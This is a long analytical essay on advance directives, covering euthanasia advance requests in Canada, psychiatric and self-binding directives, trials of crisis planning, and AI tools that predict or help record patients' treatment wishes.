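Canadian federal law does not allow medical assistance in dying (MAID) on the basis of an advance directive alone. Patients must have capacity when doctors or nurse practitioners assess them. Dying With Dignity Canada's *Dementia and medical assistance in dying (MAID)* (2023) explains that since 2021, a patient whose natural death is reasonably foreseeable and who may lose capacity before the day chosen for MAID can waive the final consent that the law otherwise requires.

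Quebec has gone further without waiting for Parliament. Since 30 October 2024, adults there have been able to make an advance request if they have a serious and incurable illness that will probably destroy their capacity. They must describe the manifestations of the illness at which they would want to die. The Canadian Press' *Dementia doctors, provinces differ on question of advance consent in MAID* (2026) reports that the province had registered 3,463 requests by 4 October 2026. Quebec's health ministry could not yet say how many had led to a death.

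Under Quebec's scheme, a person who makes an advance request for euthanasia can name a trusted third person to alert staff when the time for it seems to have come. Staff must also check the provincial registry when they learn that the patient has lost capacity. They must respect any sign that she refuses or resists, but may first assess whether she was really refusing. *Breaking down Bill C-41* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026) explains that this assessment allows for a patient who merely flinches at a needle.

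*Bill C-41 and Advance Requests for MAiD* (Magennis and Carlson, 2026) reports that Alberta passed a law banning advance requests in March 2026 but had not set a starting date by 11 November. Saskatchewan introduced a bill on 9 November that would also ban them.

The federal government introduced Bill C-41 on 27 October 2026. It would allow advance requests after a diagnosis of an incurable illness that doctors expect to take away capacity, but only in provinces that pass their own laws. According to Department of Justice Canada's *Canada moves to allow advance requests for MAID with rigorous safeguards* (2026), the patient would also have to be suffering intolerably when she receives MAID, even if every condition in her request has been met. Provinces would have to keep a registry, but the bill does not provide for a trusted third person or require anyone to check the registry, so staff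 might never learn that a request exists.

Dementia Justice Canada, a charity that wants each patient to have an independent, publicly funded lawyer, has criticized the bill's treatment of resistance. *Lawyer should champion patient rights in advance requests for MAID* (Carolino, 2026) reports the charity's complaint that the bill sets no limit on how often a practitioner may try again after being unable to tell whether the patient's words, sounds or gestures are a refusal.

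This is a weakness. Suppose a patient pulls her arm away on seven days out of ten, for reasons nobody can work out. A docter who tries on five separate days has an 83% chance of finding her calm at least once (1 − 0.7⁵). If only the calm day counts, her resistance only delays her death. A better rule would stop the process after a second unclear attempt and require somebody outside the team to review the whole pattern.

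Dying With Dignity Canada objects that the bill's suffering test is subjective and that provinces could block requests altogether. MPs have since voted 225 to 89 to send the bill to the justice committee. According to The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026), some want to split the bill because it would also permanently exclude people whose only illness is mental.

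Doctors disagree about the principle as well as the details. Catherine Ferrier, a Montreal geriatrician who leads an alliance of doctors against euthanasia, does not think advance consent to death can be valid. She argues that people who sign are only guessing how bad a later condition will be, and that they should have better care instead. Samir Sinha, a geriatrician in Toronto, sees no difficulty when a patient who made a request is plainly miserable, but is nervous when her quality of life is unclear. Laurent Boisvert, who provides MAID in Quebec, thinks the request expresses what the patient truly wants even if she later seems happy, and calls the loss of what she valued "the real suffering".

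Ferrier's objection is weaker against a law with a suffering test, because the doctor must check whether the patient is suffering as predicted. But Boisvert's answer counts the loss of what a person once valued as suffering. By that standard, Margo was suffering while she painted, and the test would exclude almost nobody who had written a request.

### Whether a request needs more authority than a refusal

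Two hypothetical women have advanced dementia and are content. One refused antibiotics in advance and now has pneumonia. The other asked in advance for euthanasia and is physically well. English law may require doctors to let the first woman die, while Dutch law forbids them to kill the second. Asscher and van de Vathorst's position would remove most of this difference by following both directives. Anyone who wants to keep the difference has to explain why following a request requires more justification than following a refusal.

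Wijsbek and Nys offer a reason based on rights. Treating people against their will violates their autonomy, whereas nobody has a right to be killed, since such a right would give doctors a duty to kill. This explains why a doctor may decline any request for euthanasia, but it does not show that a willing doctor needs an especially authoritative request. Nobody has a right to a facelift either, but if a surgeon is willing, the patient's ordinary consent is enough.

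Irreversibility, which the Dutch committee stressed, does not distinguish euthanasia from withholding treatment very well, because death from untreated pneumonia is also irreversible. It is a reason to be careful with both advance requests for euthanasia and advance refusals of treatment.

Timing is a better reason. A refusal takes effect when an illness calls for treatment, but somebody has to choose the day to carry out a request. Mrs Cornel's document was least clear on this point, and while she had capacity her answer was always "not now". Naming a condition, as Quebec requires, only partly solves the problem, because a woman may fail to recognise her children on Tuesday and greet them by name on Thursday. Tired or impatient relatives also have more opportunities to press for a request, since it can be carried out without waiting for an illness such as pneumonia. These differences justify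 requiring more precise wording and more outside scrutiny for a request than for a refusal.

The most persuasive reason is what the doctor has to do to the patient. A doctor can withhold antibiotics without touching her, but euthanasia usually means putting a needle into someone who may not know why it is there, and if she struggles, someone must hold her or drug her. Unlike a delirious patient restrained for treatment, she will never recover and be glad of it. So if she resists more than once, the doctor should stop, even if her resistance might be a reflex. A mistaken delay prolongs her suffering, which is a serious harm, but the staff can keep trying to relieve it.

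A patient's suffering shifts the comparison the other way. An advance refusal of treatment, applied to a contented patient, has to outweigh everything she still enjoys. Mrs Cornel's request had much less to outweigh, because relieving her misery was already a reason to act. Her document mainly had to show that she would have accepted death as the means. Her earlier self therefore needed less authority over her than Margo's would need to refuse antibiotics, even though what Arends did was more drastic.

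Strict conditions can lead people to die sooner than they want to. Dying With Dignity Canada says that some people with dementia have chosen to die early, while they could still consent, and lost good months with their families. Advance requests are meant to spare them that choice. The Netherlands has allowed such requests since 2002, but nearly all the patients with dementia who received euthanasia there between 2012 and 2019 did so without relying on one. If Canadian doctors are as reluctant as Dutch doctors to act on a document alone, a change in the law may give people with dementia less extra time than they hope.

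## Psychiatric advance directives and consenting in advance to be overruled

People who write a directive for a future mental health crisis can usually judge afterwards what the doctors did, because they usually recover. Mrs Cornel could never say whether her doctor had been right to end her life. People who write psychiatric directives have also usually been through such a crisis before. A man with schizophrenia who refuses a drug may remember what it did to him last time, whereas a healthy woman who refuses treatment for dementia has to guess what dementia would be like.

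Psychiatric directives therefore largely escape the objection from ignorance, and the earlier self who wrote one usually returns. But they raise a separate difficulty because patients in a crisis often object to treatment, and some have asked doctors in advance to ignore their objections.

### What people write in them

*The Content of Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Gaillard, Braun and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 42 studies of what people put in these documents or would want to put in them. People describe the early signs that they are becoming ill, such as irritability or avoiding company. They name hospitals and drugs they want or want to avoid, explain what calms them down, and list whom staff should and should not contact. Some make arrangements for their money or their pets. The reasons they give come from experience, such as the side effects of a drug or a bad stay in hospital.

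Psychiatrists have worried that patients would use directives to refuse all treatment. Eight of the 14 studies with information on this found nobody who did. Gaillard and colleagues conclude that only a very small minority would refuse every psychiatric drug. Refusals of a particular drug were much more common and appeared in 25 studies.

A directive is useful only if staff can find it. In *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues (2025) point out that an emergency crew without access to the document may take the patient to a hospital she wanted to avoid. They also list clinicians' lack of training and differences between state laws as barriers.

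Experience is not a perfect guide either. Someone who has had only one episode may not know how the next will go, and people who are well can misremember what they wanted when they were ill.

### Who can override a refusal

In Germany, doctors must follow a valid and specific refusal of psychiatric treatment, even if the treatment would be in the patient's medical interest. In American states and parts of Australia, according to Gaillard and colleagues, doctors can override a directive for the patient's medical benefit. Suppose a man refuses haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, because it once gave him painful muscle spasms. A German psychiatrist would have to find another treatment or give none, while a psychiatrist in a place that allows overrides may be able to give him haloperidol anyway.

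Vermont's legislature tried a compromise in 1998. Its Act 114 let health professionals ask a family court for permission to medicate a committed patient against her directive. The court could not grant permission until staff had followed the directive for 45 days. If she had not improved significantly by then and still lacked capacity, the judge could authorise the drugs without considering the directive further.

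Nancy Hargrave, a Vermont woman with paranoid schizophrenia, challenged the Act. Doctors had medicated her over her objections in 1997, after she was found not competent to refuse. In April 1999 she signed a directive refusing all psychiatric drugs and electroconvulsive therapy, and she sued the state thirteen days later.

She won in *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), when the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the Act violated the Americans with Disabilities Act, which forbids public bodies to discriminate against disabled people. The judges compared patients who had lost capacity through mental illness with patients who had lost it through physical illness or injury. A physically ill or injured patient's directive stayed in force unless a probate court appointed a guardian to protect her interests. Only psychiatric patients could have their directives overridden in the family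 court.

Vermont answered that committed patients are dangerous. The judges replied that the state could commit someone who was a danger only to herself, and that nobody reassessed the danger before overriding her directive. *An Americans With Disabilities Act Critique of Advance Direction Override Provisions* (2016) argues that many other states' laws also lack this individual assessment.

Some psychiatrists were alarmed, and *Psychiatric Advance Directives and the Treatment of Committed Patients*, a column in a psychiatric journal, warned that directives might now be an "ironclad bulwark" against involuntary medication outside emergencies. The later *Hargrave v. Vermont and the Quality of Care* argues that a right to refuse treatment had been workable only because courts or doctors could override refusals.

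The judges objected only to a rule that singled out the mentally ill. They said that a state could still demand more competence from anyone who signs a directive, and could let courts override any incapacitated patient's directive when following it would substantially burden the state's interests. Doctors in Vermont can still medicate an objecting psychiatric patient with a family court order or in an emergency (Vermont Ethics Network, 2025).

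Hargrave revoked her directive during the case, but the case continued because by then she was suing on behalf of a class of patients.

A refusal of all medication weakens one advantage of psychiatric directives, because a patient who goes without treatment may not recover enough to reconsider. In this respect it resembles a refusal made before dementia. But Hargrave knew what the drugs were like because she had already taken them. A trial period like Vermont's 45 days seems sensible, since it gives the patient's plan a chance to work. The faults in Vermont's version were that it applied only to psychiatric patients and that Hargrave's wishes counted for nothing once it ended.

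Doctors in England and Wales can usually override an advance refusal of psychiatric medication if the patient is detained. The *Mental Health Act 2025* contains a better rule, which is not yet in force. Except in urgent cases, a doctor would need a compelling reason to override the refusal and a certificate from an independent second doctor. A reason would count as compelling only if no other appropriate treatment were available or the patient had refused all the others too. So the man who refused haloperidol would not get it if there were another suitable drug that he had not refused. Doctors could still medicate someone who had refused every drug, as Hargrave did, but people usually refuse only some drugs, and the rule would protect those refusals.

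### Trials of crisis planning

Most trials in this field test whether helping people to write a plan reduces compulsory admission to hospital. *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission* (Tinland et al., 2022) reports one such trial at seven French mental health facilities. It included 394 adults with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, all of whom had been compulsorily admitted in the previous year. Half were invited to write a directive with a trained peer worker, who also helped them share it with relatives and psychiatrists.

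Over the next twelve months, 27.0% of this group had a compulsory admission, compared with 39.9% of the control group. That is about one fewer person admitted under compulsion for every eight who received the offer. The directive group also reported fewer symptoms and a greater sense of control. But total admissions did not differ significantly, so some patients may have gone into hospital voluntarily instead of under compulsion. Quality of life and patients' relationships with their clinicians did not differ significantly either.

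English researchers studied a similar document, the joint crisis plan. In the protocol for the CRIMSON trial, Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2010) describe it as a statement of the patient's wishes that she draws up with her clinical team and an independent facilitator. In the pilot trial, reported in *Randomised Controlled Trial of Joint Crisis Plans to Reduce Compulsory Treatment*, staff used compulsory powers on 13% of patients with a plan over fifteen months, compared with 27% of those without one. Patients with plans spent an average of 14 days detained, compared with 31 for those without. CRIMSON, the full trial that followed, found no significant reduction in compulsory admissions.

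The pilot's result may have been due to chance, or the plans may have worked less well once many more clinicians had to take part. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits*, which reports a Dutch trial that did find fewer court-ordered admissions, gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers had to monitor the clinicians intensively, and doubted that ordinary services would manage without that monitoring.

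Kisely's *Involvement of patients in planning their future treatment may reduce compulsory admissions* summarises a meta-analysis of four trials of advance directives by de Jong and colleagues, which found that compulsory admissions fell by 23% (confidence interval 2% to 40%). If 40 in 100 patients would otherwise have a compulsory admission, the best estimate is that planning would reduce this to 31, though anything from 24 to 39 is compatible with the data. Many of the trials had an unclear or high risk of bias. A second meta-analysis, of crisis planning, found a fall of 25%, but so few trials existed that the two results are very unlikely to be independent.

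Roa Contreras and colleagues list lower rates of involuntary hospitalisation among the established benefits of directives. This seems slightly too confident after CRIMSON, though the French result is a good reason to think planning can work when peer workers help. *A crisis planning and monitoring intervention to reduce compulsory hospital readmissions* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2024) is the protocol for a further trial in Britain, a feasibility study mainly intended to find out whether a larger trial would be practical.

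All these trials compare people who had help writing a plan with people who did not, so they test the process of planning rather than whether doctors should have to obey the plan. To test that, researchers would have to give both groups the same plans and make them binding for only one group.

The Dutch trial illustrates how planning could help even if the plans were not binding. Court-ordered admissions fell more when patients made the plan with their clinician than when they made it with a patient advocate. The researchers speculate that clinicians who had helped write a plan were more confident about what to do in a crisis and stepped in earlier, while the patient would still agree to come in.

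Compulsory admissions are also a poor measure of success for people who have requested them in advance. If a woman asks doctors in her directive to admit her even if she objects, and they do, a trial using this measure would count her admission as a failure.

### A request to be overruled

A self-binding directive is a psychiatric directive in which a person consents in advance to compulsory admission or treatment. It is also called a Ulysses contract, after the Greek hero who had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while the Sirens sang. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, a German study, explains that such a directive also differs from other psychiatric directives because its author cannot revoke it in the circumstances for which she wrote it.

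In an invented example, Nadia has bipolar disorder and has had three manic episodes. In the last one she spent her savings in nine days and lost her job. She is now well, and writes that if she has almost no sleep for three nights and suddenly starts spending, she wants doctors to admit her for up to a week, even if she objects. She asks her sister to alert them. A year later she has slept six hours in three nights and bought a motorbike she cannot ride. Her sister calls the clinic, and Nadia tells the psychiatrist to go away.

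The argument for admitting her runs as follows:

1. When Nadia wrote the directive, she had capacity and knew from experience what mania does to her.
2. She freely asked for admission once these signs appeared, and foresaw that she would object.
3. The signs have appeared, and she no longer has the capacity to decide about admission.
4. Her objection is therefore not a competent change of mind.
5. A competent decision about one's own treatment outweighs a later objection made without capacity, at least if the treatment is brief and the person will probably recover and endorse it.
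6. Therefore the doctors may admit her.

Premise 5 is much easier to accept than Dworkin's conclusion about Margo. Nadia resembles his deranged Jehovah's Witness, since she lacks capacity now and will have to live with the consequences later. People who disagree about dementia, as Dworkin and Carter do, can therefore agree that the earlier self should prevail in cases of self-binding.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

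*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who might use such a directive. A British charity sent the survey to the 20,134 people on its mailing list in late 2017. Of the 932 respondents with bipolar disorder, 77% thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 13% were undecided and 10% were against it.

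The researchers then analysed the reasons 565 of these people gave. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking or their decisions. Only 13% mentioned practical benefits, such as getting treatment sooner. One supporter who gives staff permission to detain her if necessary wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

Being detained does not seem to have made people less likely to support self-binding. In the survey, 165 of the 193 people who had been detained (85%) supported it, compared with about 80% of the others.

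These results probably overstate support. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, even counting carers, and people who were bitter about psychiatry may never have joined the list. Most respondents were white British, and about two thirds had a degree or diploma. They were also answering a rather loose question about whether staff should respect a person's advance care plan even if she no longer agrees with it during an episode. The question didn't mention hospital or force, so someone could say yes while thinking of a plan that refuses a drug.

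Gergel and colleagues nevertheless think the answers count against the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which supports advance planning but wants states to abolish involuntary treatment. If states did that, no doctor could carry out Nadia's instruction. Majority approval could not justify forcing treatment on the minority who object, but a self-binding clause applies only to people who choose to include one in their directive.

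### If she can still decide

The most serious objection concerns premise 3. On the third night, Nadia may be talking fast and spending money but still be able to explain what a hospital is, why her sister is worried and why she would rather stay at home. If she has capacity, the argument fails. But if the doctors wait until she has obviously lost capacity, she may already have spent her savings. The clause is meant to apply early in an episode, when she is most likely to still have capacity.

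Gergel and colleagues describe this as the main worry that has held back self-binding directives. Some writers would enforce them whether or not the person has capacity. Others would go by her long-term values or the risk she faces, or treat capacity as a matter of degree. Most survey respondents, though, seemed to assume that a directive would take effect only once they could no longer decide. Only twelve raised the worry that it might take effect too soon. One undecided respondent said, "Were I manic I might still have insight, were I psychotic probably not."

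None of these proposals is convincing if Nadia can weigh the decision. She would then be like the Witness who begs for blood while lucid, and a person who is able to decide must be able to cancel her own instructions. Her supporters in the survey cannot settle this by saying that illness distorts their thinking, because people can think badly, as many do when they are tired or in love, and still be competent.

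The directive is still useful at this stage. With it, a psychiatrist may visit Nadia on the third night instead of the tenth and be better able to assess her. Nadia may be able to choose between two operations but unable to take seriously the possibility that she is becoming manic, even though this has happened three times before. If she has described in the directive how she argues at this point in an episode, the psychiatrist can compare that description with how she is arguing now.

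People can mistake ordinary behaviour for illness, or miss an illness as it begins. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, interviewed people in the Netherlands who had such directives or had worked with them. One said it was hard to know when ordinary excitement was turning into mania. Another recalled that her sister had once rung staff to say she was becoming ill. Staff replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong, but within a few weeks it was clear her sister had been right.

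### If the illness is part of her

Someone might reply that the manic Nadia is as real as the well one. Of the 65 survey respondents who explained why they rejected self-binding, 26 said their thinking when unwell was valid. One wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". Another said they enjoy mania and make progress during it that would be impossible in hospital.

A person who values mania when she is well can leave treatment for mania out of her directive and ask for help only with depression. The clause consenting to be overruled is meant for people who, on reflection, do not want their manic wishes to decide what happens to them.

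The case is harder when someone values mania only while she is manic. Jaworska might say that Nadia still values something then and so keeps her authority. But Jaworska's patient with Alzheimer's had lost the ability to act on values she had held all along, whereas Nadia's admiration for her manic plans may vanish within two weeks, and she will still have to pay for the motorbike. Whichever Nadia is authentic, the one who recovers will bear nearly all the harm.

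This reply depends on how long each state lasts. If Nadia were manic for ten months of the year and regretted it for two, it would be much less obvious that her wishes in those two months should govern the other ten. Her case would then be more like that of Margo, whose new way of living is the only one she has left.

Some supporters of self-binding said that they become a different person when ill. They probably did not mean this literally, and the literal claim would not support self-binding. If Nadia became someone else when manic, the well Nadia would have no more right to commit her to hospital than to commit a neighbour.

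### If someone pressed her to sign

Nadia may have agreed to the clause because her family was exhausted or because she depended on a psychiatrist who recommended it. Few survey respondents raised this concern, but one who rejected self-binding wrote that "my family are very controlling". People under that kind of pressure may be less likely to answer a survey about it.

Medical Xpress' *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages, research finds* (2023) reports that researchers who compared Germany, the Netherlands and England recommended a neutral witness for the drafting of directives. They give the example of a psychiatrist who favours drugs that the patient would rather refuse because of severe side effects.

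Vermont, which lost the Hargrave case, has demanding rules for these clauses. The Vermont Ethics Network's *Medical Decision-Making* explains that a person can authorise her proxy to consent to treatment over her later objection. She must name the treatments and acknowledge in writing that she is giving up her right to refuse them. Her proxy must accept the responsibility, and a clinician must confirm that she seemed to understand the benefits, risks and alternatives. A lawyer, an ombudsman or another approved person must also explain the clause to her and confirm that she appeared free from duress.

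These precautions are proportionate to what she is giving up, but each extra signature will discourage some people who want the clause. They also check for pressure only on the day she signs. A sister who behaved well then may, after a quarrel, be quick to report a sleepless night, which is a reason for a psychiatrist to confirm the signs independently.

### Endorsement after recovery

Nadia will be well again and can then say whether the doctors were right, which is a form of the later consent that Davis discusses. Gergel and colleagues mention a small body of research in which a substantial proportion of patients later thought their involuntary treatment had been justified.

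Later approval alone cannot justify the admission, however. The doctors have to act before she gives it, so they can rely only on a prediction. If the prediction were enough, they could also force treatment on any competent patient who was likely to thank them for it, and nobody would need to write a directive. Nadia's earlier request separates her from a patient whose doctors merely expect gratitude.

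Her approval is also less reliable evidence than it seems. Suppose doctors admit Nadia during ten such spells, seven of which would have turned into full mania if nobody had intervened. Three of the admissions were unnecessary, but she recovers each time and may be grateful each time, because neither she nor anyone else can tell which admissions prevented mania. She may also find it hard to criticise a psychiatrist she still depends on.

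Experience can also count against treatment. Hargrave refused all psychiatric drugs after doctors had forced them on her. If Nadia's hindsight gives weight to her request for admission, Hargrave's should give weight to her refusal. A psychiatrist who trusts patients' hindsight only when it favours treatment is relying on his or her own opinion instead.

A patient's endorsement after treatment is most useful for deciding whether to follow the directive at the next admission. The three-country study recommends that the patient, a relative and the doctor meet after treatment to see whether it followed her wishes, and change the directive if she wants. One person van Melle and colleagues interviewed said she had learned more with each episode and could now name the drugs that suited her. If Nadia has been admitted twice under the clause and kept it both times, doctors have far better grounds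 for using it again than they did at first. If she says after the first admission that it was a mistake, they should treat the clause as suspended until she signs it again.

### Dutch law

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with a law on self-binding directives. It introduced its first in 2008 and replaced it with a new one in 2020. A judge must still authorise compulsory care, but decides whether the circumstances described in the directive have occurred instead of applying the usual test of serious harm. One Dutch patient explained that without a directive staff could not admit her in time, because "I just don't reach that level".

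Van Melle and colleagues interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. Most patients and professionals thought the main benefit of a directive was greater autonomy. Some said it could even prevent compulsory care, because patients who were reminded of what they had wanted would accept treatment voluntarily. A psychologist described a patient who had asked to be given medication immediately because starting it late could double the length of her stay.

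The participants were less impressed by how the system worked. A nurse practitioner recalled a patient whose authorisation took longer than the three days it should have taken, even though everybody, including the court, agreed it was urgent. In another case, the outpatient team told the ward about a patient's directive a week after she arrived, so she went without the drugs she had asked for. A psychiatrist pointed out that some people go "from zero to one hundred" too fast for any directive to help.

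If a court takes a week to respond to three sleepless nights, Nadia will probably meet the ordinary test for compulsory care by the time it decides, and her directive will have achieved nothing. Van Melle and colleagues favour a faster procedure in which her psychiatrist and a person she trusts apply together, and a judge hears her and decides within 24 hours. That would be an improvement, provided the hearing is serious. A judge who meets Nadia on the third night may find that she can still decide for herself.

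Few Dutch patients have a self-binding directive. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed only patients who had one and professionals who had worked with them, so it is not surprising that hardly anyone raised fundamental objections. People who object on principle would presumably not have signed. The researchers nevertheless suggest that such objections do not apply in practice.

### Advance choice documents in England and Wales

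The Mental Health Act 2025 creates advance choice documents for England and Wales. Its provisions headed *Help and information for patients* define one as a written statement of a person's decisions, wishes or feelings about psychiatric admission, detention or treatment. Like other directives, it applies only when the person has lost capacity for the matter in question. Health bodies will have to provide information about these documents and help people to write them where they consider it appropriate. They must also bear in mind the benefits of writing one within a year of leaving hospital.

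The duties are not yet in force. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act 2025* lists the few sections that took effect on 18 February 2026, and the section containing these duties is not among them. In April a health minister said that revising the Act's code of practice would take priority in 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2026). *Preparing for the Mental Health Act 2025*, by Dalley, Woods and Crackett, said in July that the reforms would probably take ten years. NHS Providers, which represents health service trusts, expects the first significant phase in 2028, while *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*, by the law firm Kennedys, gives 2027.

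Even then, an advance choice document will not be a self-binding directive in the Dutch sense. Doctors will have to consider what Nadia wrote when they decide how to treat her, but her consent will not lower the threshold for detaining her. The Act will raise that threshold by allowing detention only if she or someone else may otherwise suffer serious harm to health or safety. Losing her savings would not obviously qualify. Her sister could show the psychiatrist the document as evidence that sleeplessness and sudden spending have led to something worse before, but the psychiatrist would have to judge whether serious harm was likely this time.

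## Using AI to predict or record what a patient would want

Few patients leave a directive as detailed as Nadia's. Most American adults have none, and existing directives may be vague or out of date. Someone close to the patient then has to work out what she would have wanted, and people are only moderately good at this.

A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imaginary situations and their surrogates tried to predict the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), by the same three researchers, reports that surrogates in 2,595 pairs were right about 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or had discussed her wishes with them. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates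 were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current health but only 58% of the time about treatment in dementia, where random guessing would be right half the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a 2024 review, gives a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

### Predicting from similar patients

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as well as surrogates do. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and otherwise does not want it. In situations taken from the earlier studies, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. Both figures are higher than surrogates' overall accuracy of 68%, probably because the situations that suited the comparison were easier.

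On average, surrogates who knew the patient predicted no better than a single rule applied to everybody. But such a rule is wrong about everyone with a minority view. For example, it would be wrong about a man who thinks of himself as a fighter and wants life support whatever happens, while his relatives probably know that about him.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe how it would work:

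1. Researchers survey a large number of people about the treatment they would want in various medical situations, and about their age, religion, education, health and values.
2. A statistical model estimates how these characteristics relate to treatment choices.
3. When a patient loses capacity, her doctor enters her characteristics and her medical condition.
4. The model gives the probability that she would want the treatment.

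Suppose the model predicts that 90% of people like her would refuse antibiotics for pneumonia in advanced Alzheimer's. Rid and Wendler suggest that the doctor and family could discuss this figure, follow it unless the family objects, or follow it unless they have a compelling reason to think it conflicts with her values. Under the third option, a daughter who wanted her mother treated would have to argue that the prediction did not fit her mother's values.

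### Predicting from the patient's own words

An obvious complaint is that the 90% are other people. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a personalised predictor, the P4. They would start with a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. They would then fine-tune it, or train it further, on material by or about one person, such as emails, blog posts, medical records, transcripts of conversations with doctors and answers to questions about hypothetical illnesses. This makes the model's output more like what that person would write. Developers could give medical records more influence than, say, a list of purchases by repeating them more often in the training.

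Doctors could then ask the model about a particular treatment. It would describe what the patient would probably choose, how far she would want her family involved, and how strong and certain those preferences were. Ideally, she would have agreed to this beforehand. She could have excluded material that no longer represented her, such as social media posts from more than ten years ago.

A model trained on a patient's own writing produces an answer even if she never wrote anything relevant. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, points out that if she never mentioned illness, religion or death, the answer has to come from general patterns in the text the model learned from before it was given hers. It would then be a guess based on other people, perhaps written in her style. Her family could not tell, because nobody can yet reliably trace such an answer back to a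 particular email.

### What the tests have found

Researchers usually test prediction programs on people who still have capacity. They ask each person what treatment they would want, withhold the answer from the program, and compare it with the program's prediction.

In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke, Schopp and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another information that medical records are likely to contain, and the third fuller information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, with an accuracy of up to 70.6%. How impressive that is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. If 65% did, a program that always answered yes would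 be right 65% of the time.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023, on 50 simulated cancer patients. Each patient chose repeatedly between two treatments that differed in survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 examples of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted 70.5% of that patient's other choices correctly. In a separate experiment, its accuracy was 53% with five examples and 64% with ten, and further examples helped little. The same team's *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, from May 2026, used 605 simulated patients choosing between two possible kidney transplants. Accuracy was 75.5% with one earlier choice and 80.0% with five.

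Newer models might well do better. But the researchers generated these patients' choices from statistical patterns in real patients' answers, so the tests cannot show how well a program would perform for a woman who changes her mind over twenty years.

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher figure from a study outside medicine, in which researchers interviewed 1,052 people and used language models to simulate their answers to a social survey. The simulations matched people's answers about 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues say that 85% accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve.

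But a simulation that reaches 85% of a person's own consistency is less than 85% accurate. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes a similar project in which the simulations reached 87.7% of people's own consistency. Their accuracy was 71.7%, which implies that people repeated about 82% of their own answers. That 71.7% is close to the figures for surrogates, although the questions were different.

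Earp and colleagues had not completed a prototype of their own predictor by April 2026. Ahmad, a researcher at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, was preparing to test models on patient data. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, he can verify a prediction only if the patient survives and later confirms it. Patients who can confirm a prediction have recovered, so even good results would be weak evidence about patients with dementia.

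### Training an agent to record one's wishes

AI could also help people state their wishes while they still have capacity. For *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) built a prototype, ACPAgent, and tried it in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68. Six could not name anyone they would trust as a proxy.

In four workshops, participants entered what they enjoyed in life, what they wanted from medical care, and how much pain and expense they would accept to live longer. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives disagreeing about what to do. For each situation, they first decided whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation, which the language model GPT-4o generated from their answers. They said whether they agreed with it and could correct it for the next round. Nine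 of the 15 participants revised at least one stated preference.

The agent matched participants' original choices in 56 of 75 cases, or 75%. In nine other cases, it recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen and they accepted its answer, which raised agreement to 65 cases, or 86.7%. The 75% figure is the better measure of how well the agent predicted their choices.

In those nine cases, the agent's reasons may have helped people to think, or people may have deferred to a fluent explanation. One woman said the agent gave her words for what she was feeling. A man complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged him. A sensible precaution for anyone using an agent to write a directive is to write down their own answer first, as these participants did, and keep it with the final version.

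Several participants wanted to record their wishes while they were lucid. One woman said, "I want to do it in advance when things are not drastic." A man whose mother had wanted a quiet death remembered panicking in her last hours and telling the doctor the wrong thing.

They also expected their wishes to change with their stage of life. A 58-year-old woman with grown-up children said she was ready to let nature take its course, and contrasted herself with a younger mother in her group. She liked the idea of an agent that would be a "buddy" to her as she aged, but she was uneasy about a system that kept learning and still preferred the stability of a fixed document. One system could probably satisfy both wishes only if she had to approve every change.

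Some participants wanted a human witness, or wanted a doctor or relative to take final responsibility. Earp and colleagues mention a proposal that would fit these wishes fairly well. The personalised predictor would draft a directive, and the person would edit and approve it while competent, so that she could correct its mistakes and the decision would be her own.

### A prediction that the patient cannot correct

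A patient who has permanently lost capacity cannot correct a prediction of what she would have wanted. Suppose Margo had left no directive, and a model trained on her old emails predicts that she would refuse antibiotics. She is cheerful and may even ask for the medicine, but this would not show that the prediction was wrong, because the personalised predictor is meant to estimate what she wanted when she was last autonomous. If she dies untreated, nobody can ask her afterwards. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that even when a patient recovers, the illness may have changed her, so her answer may differ from what she would have said before.

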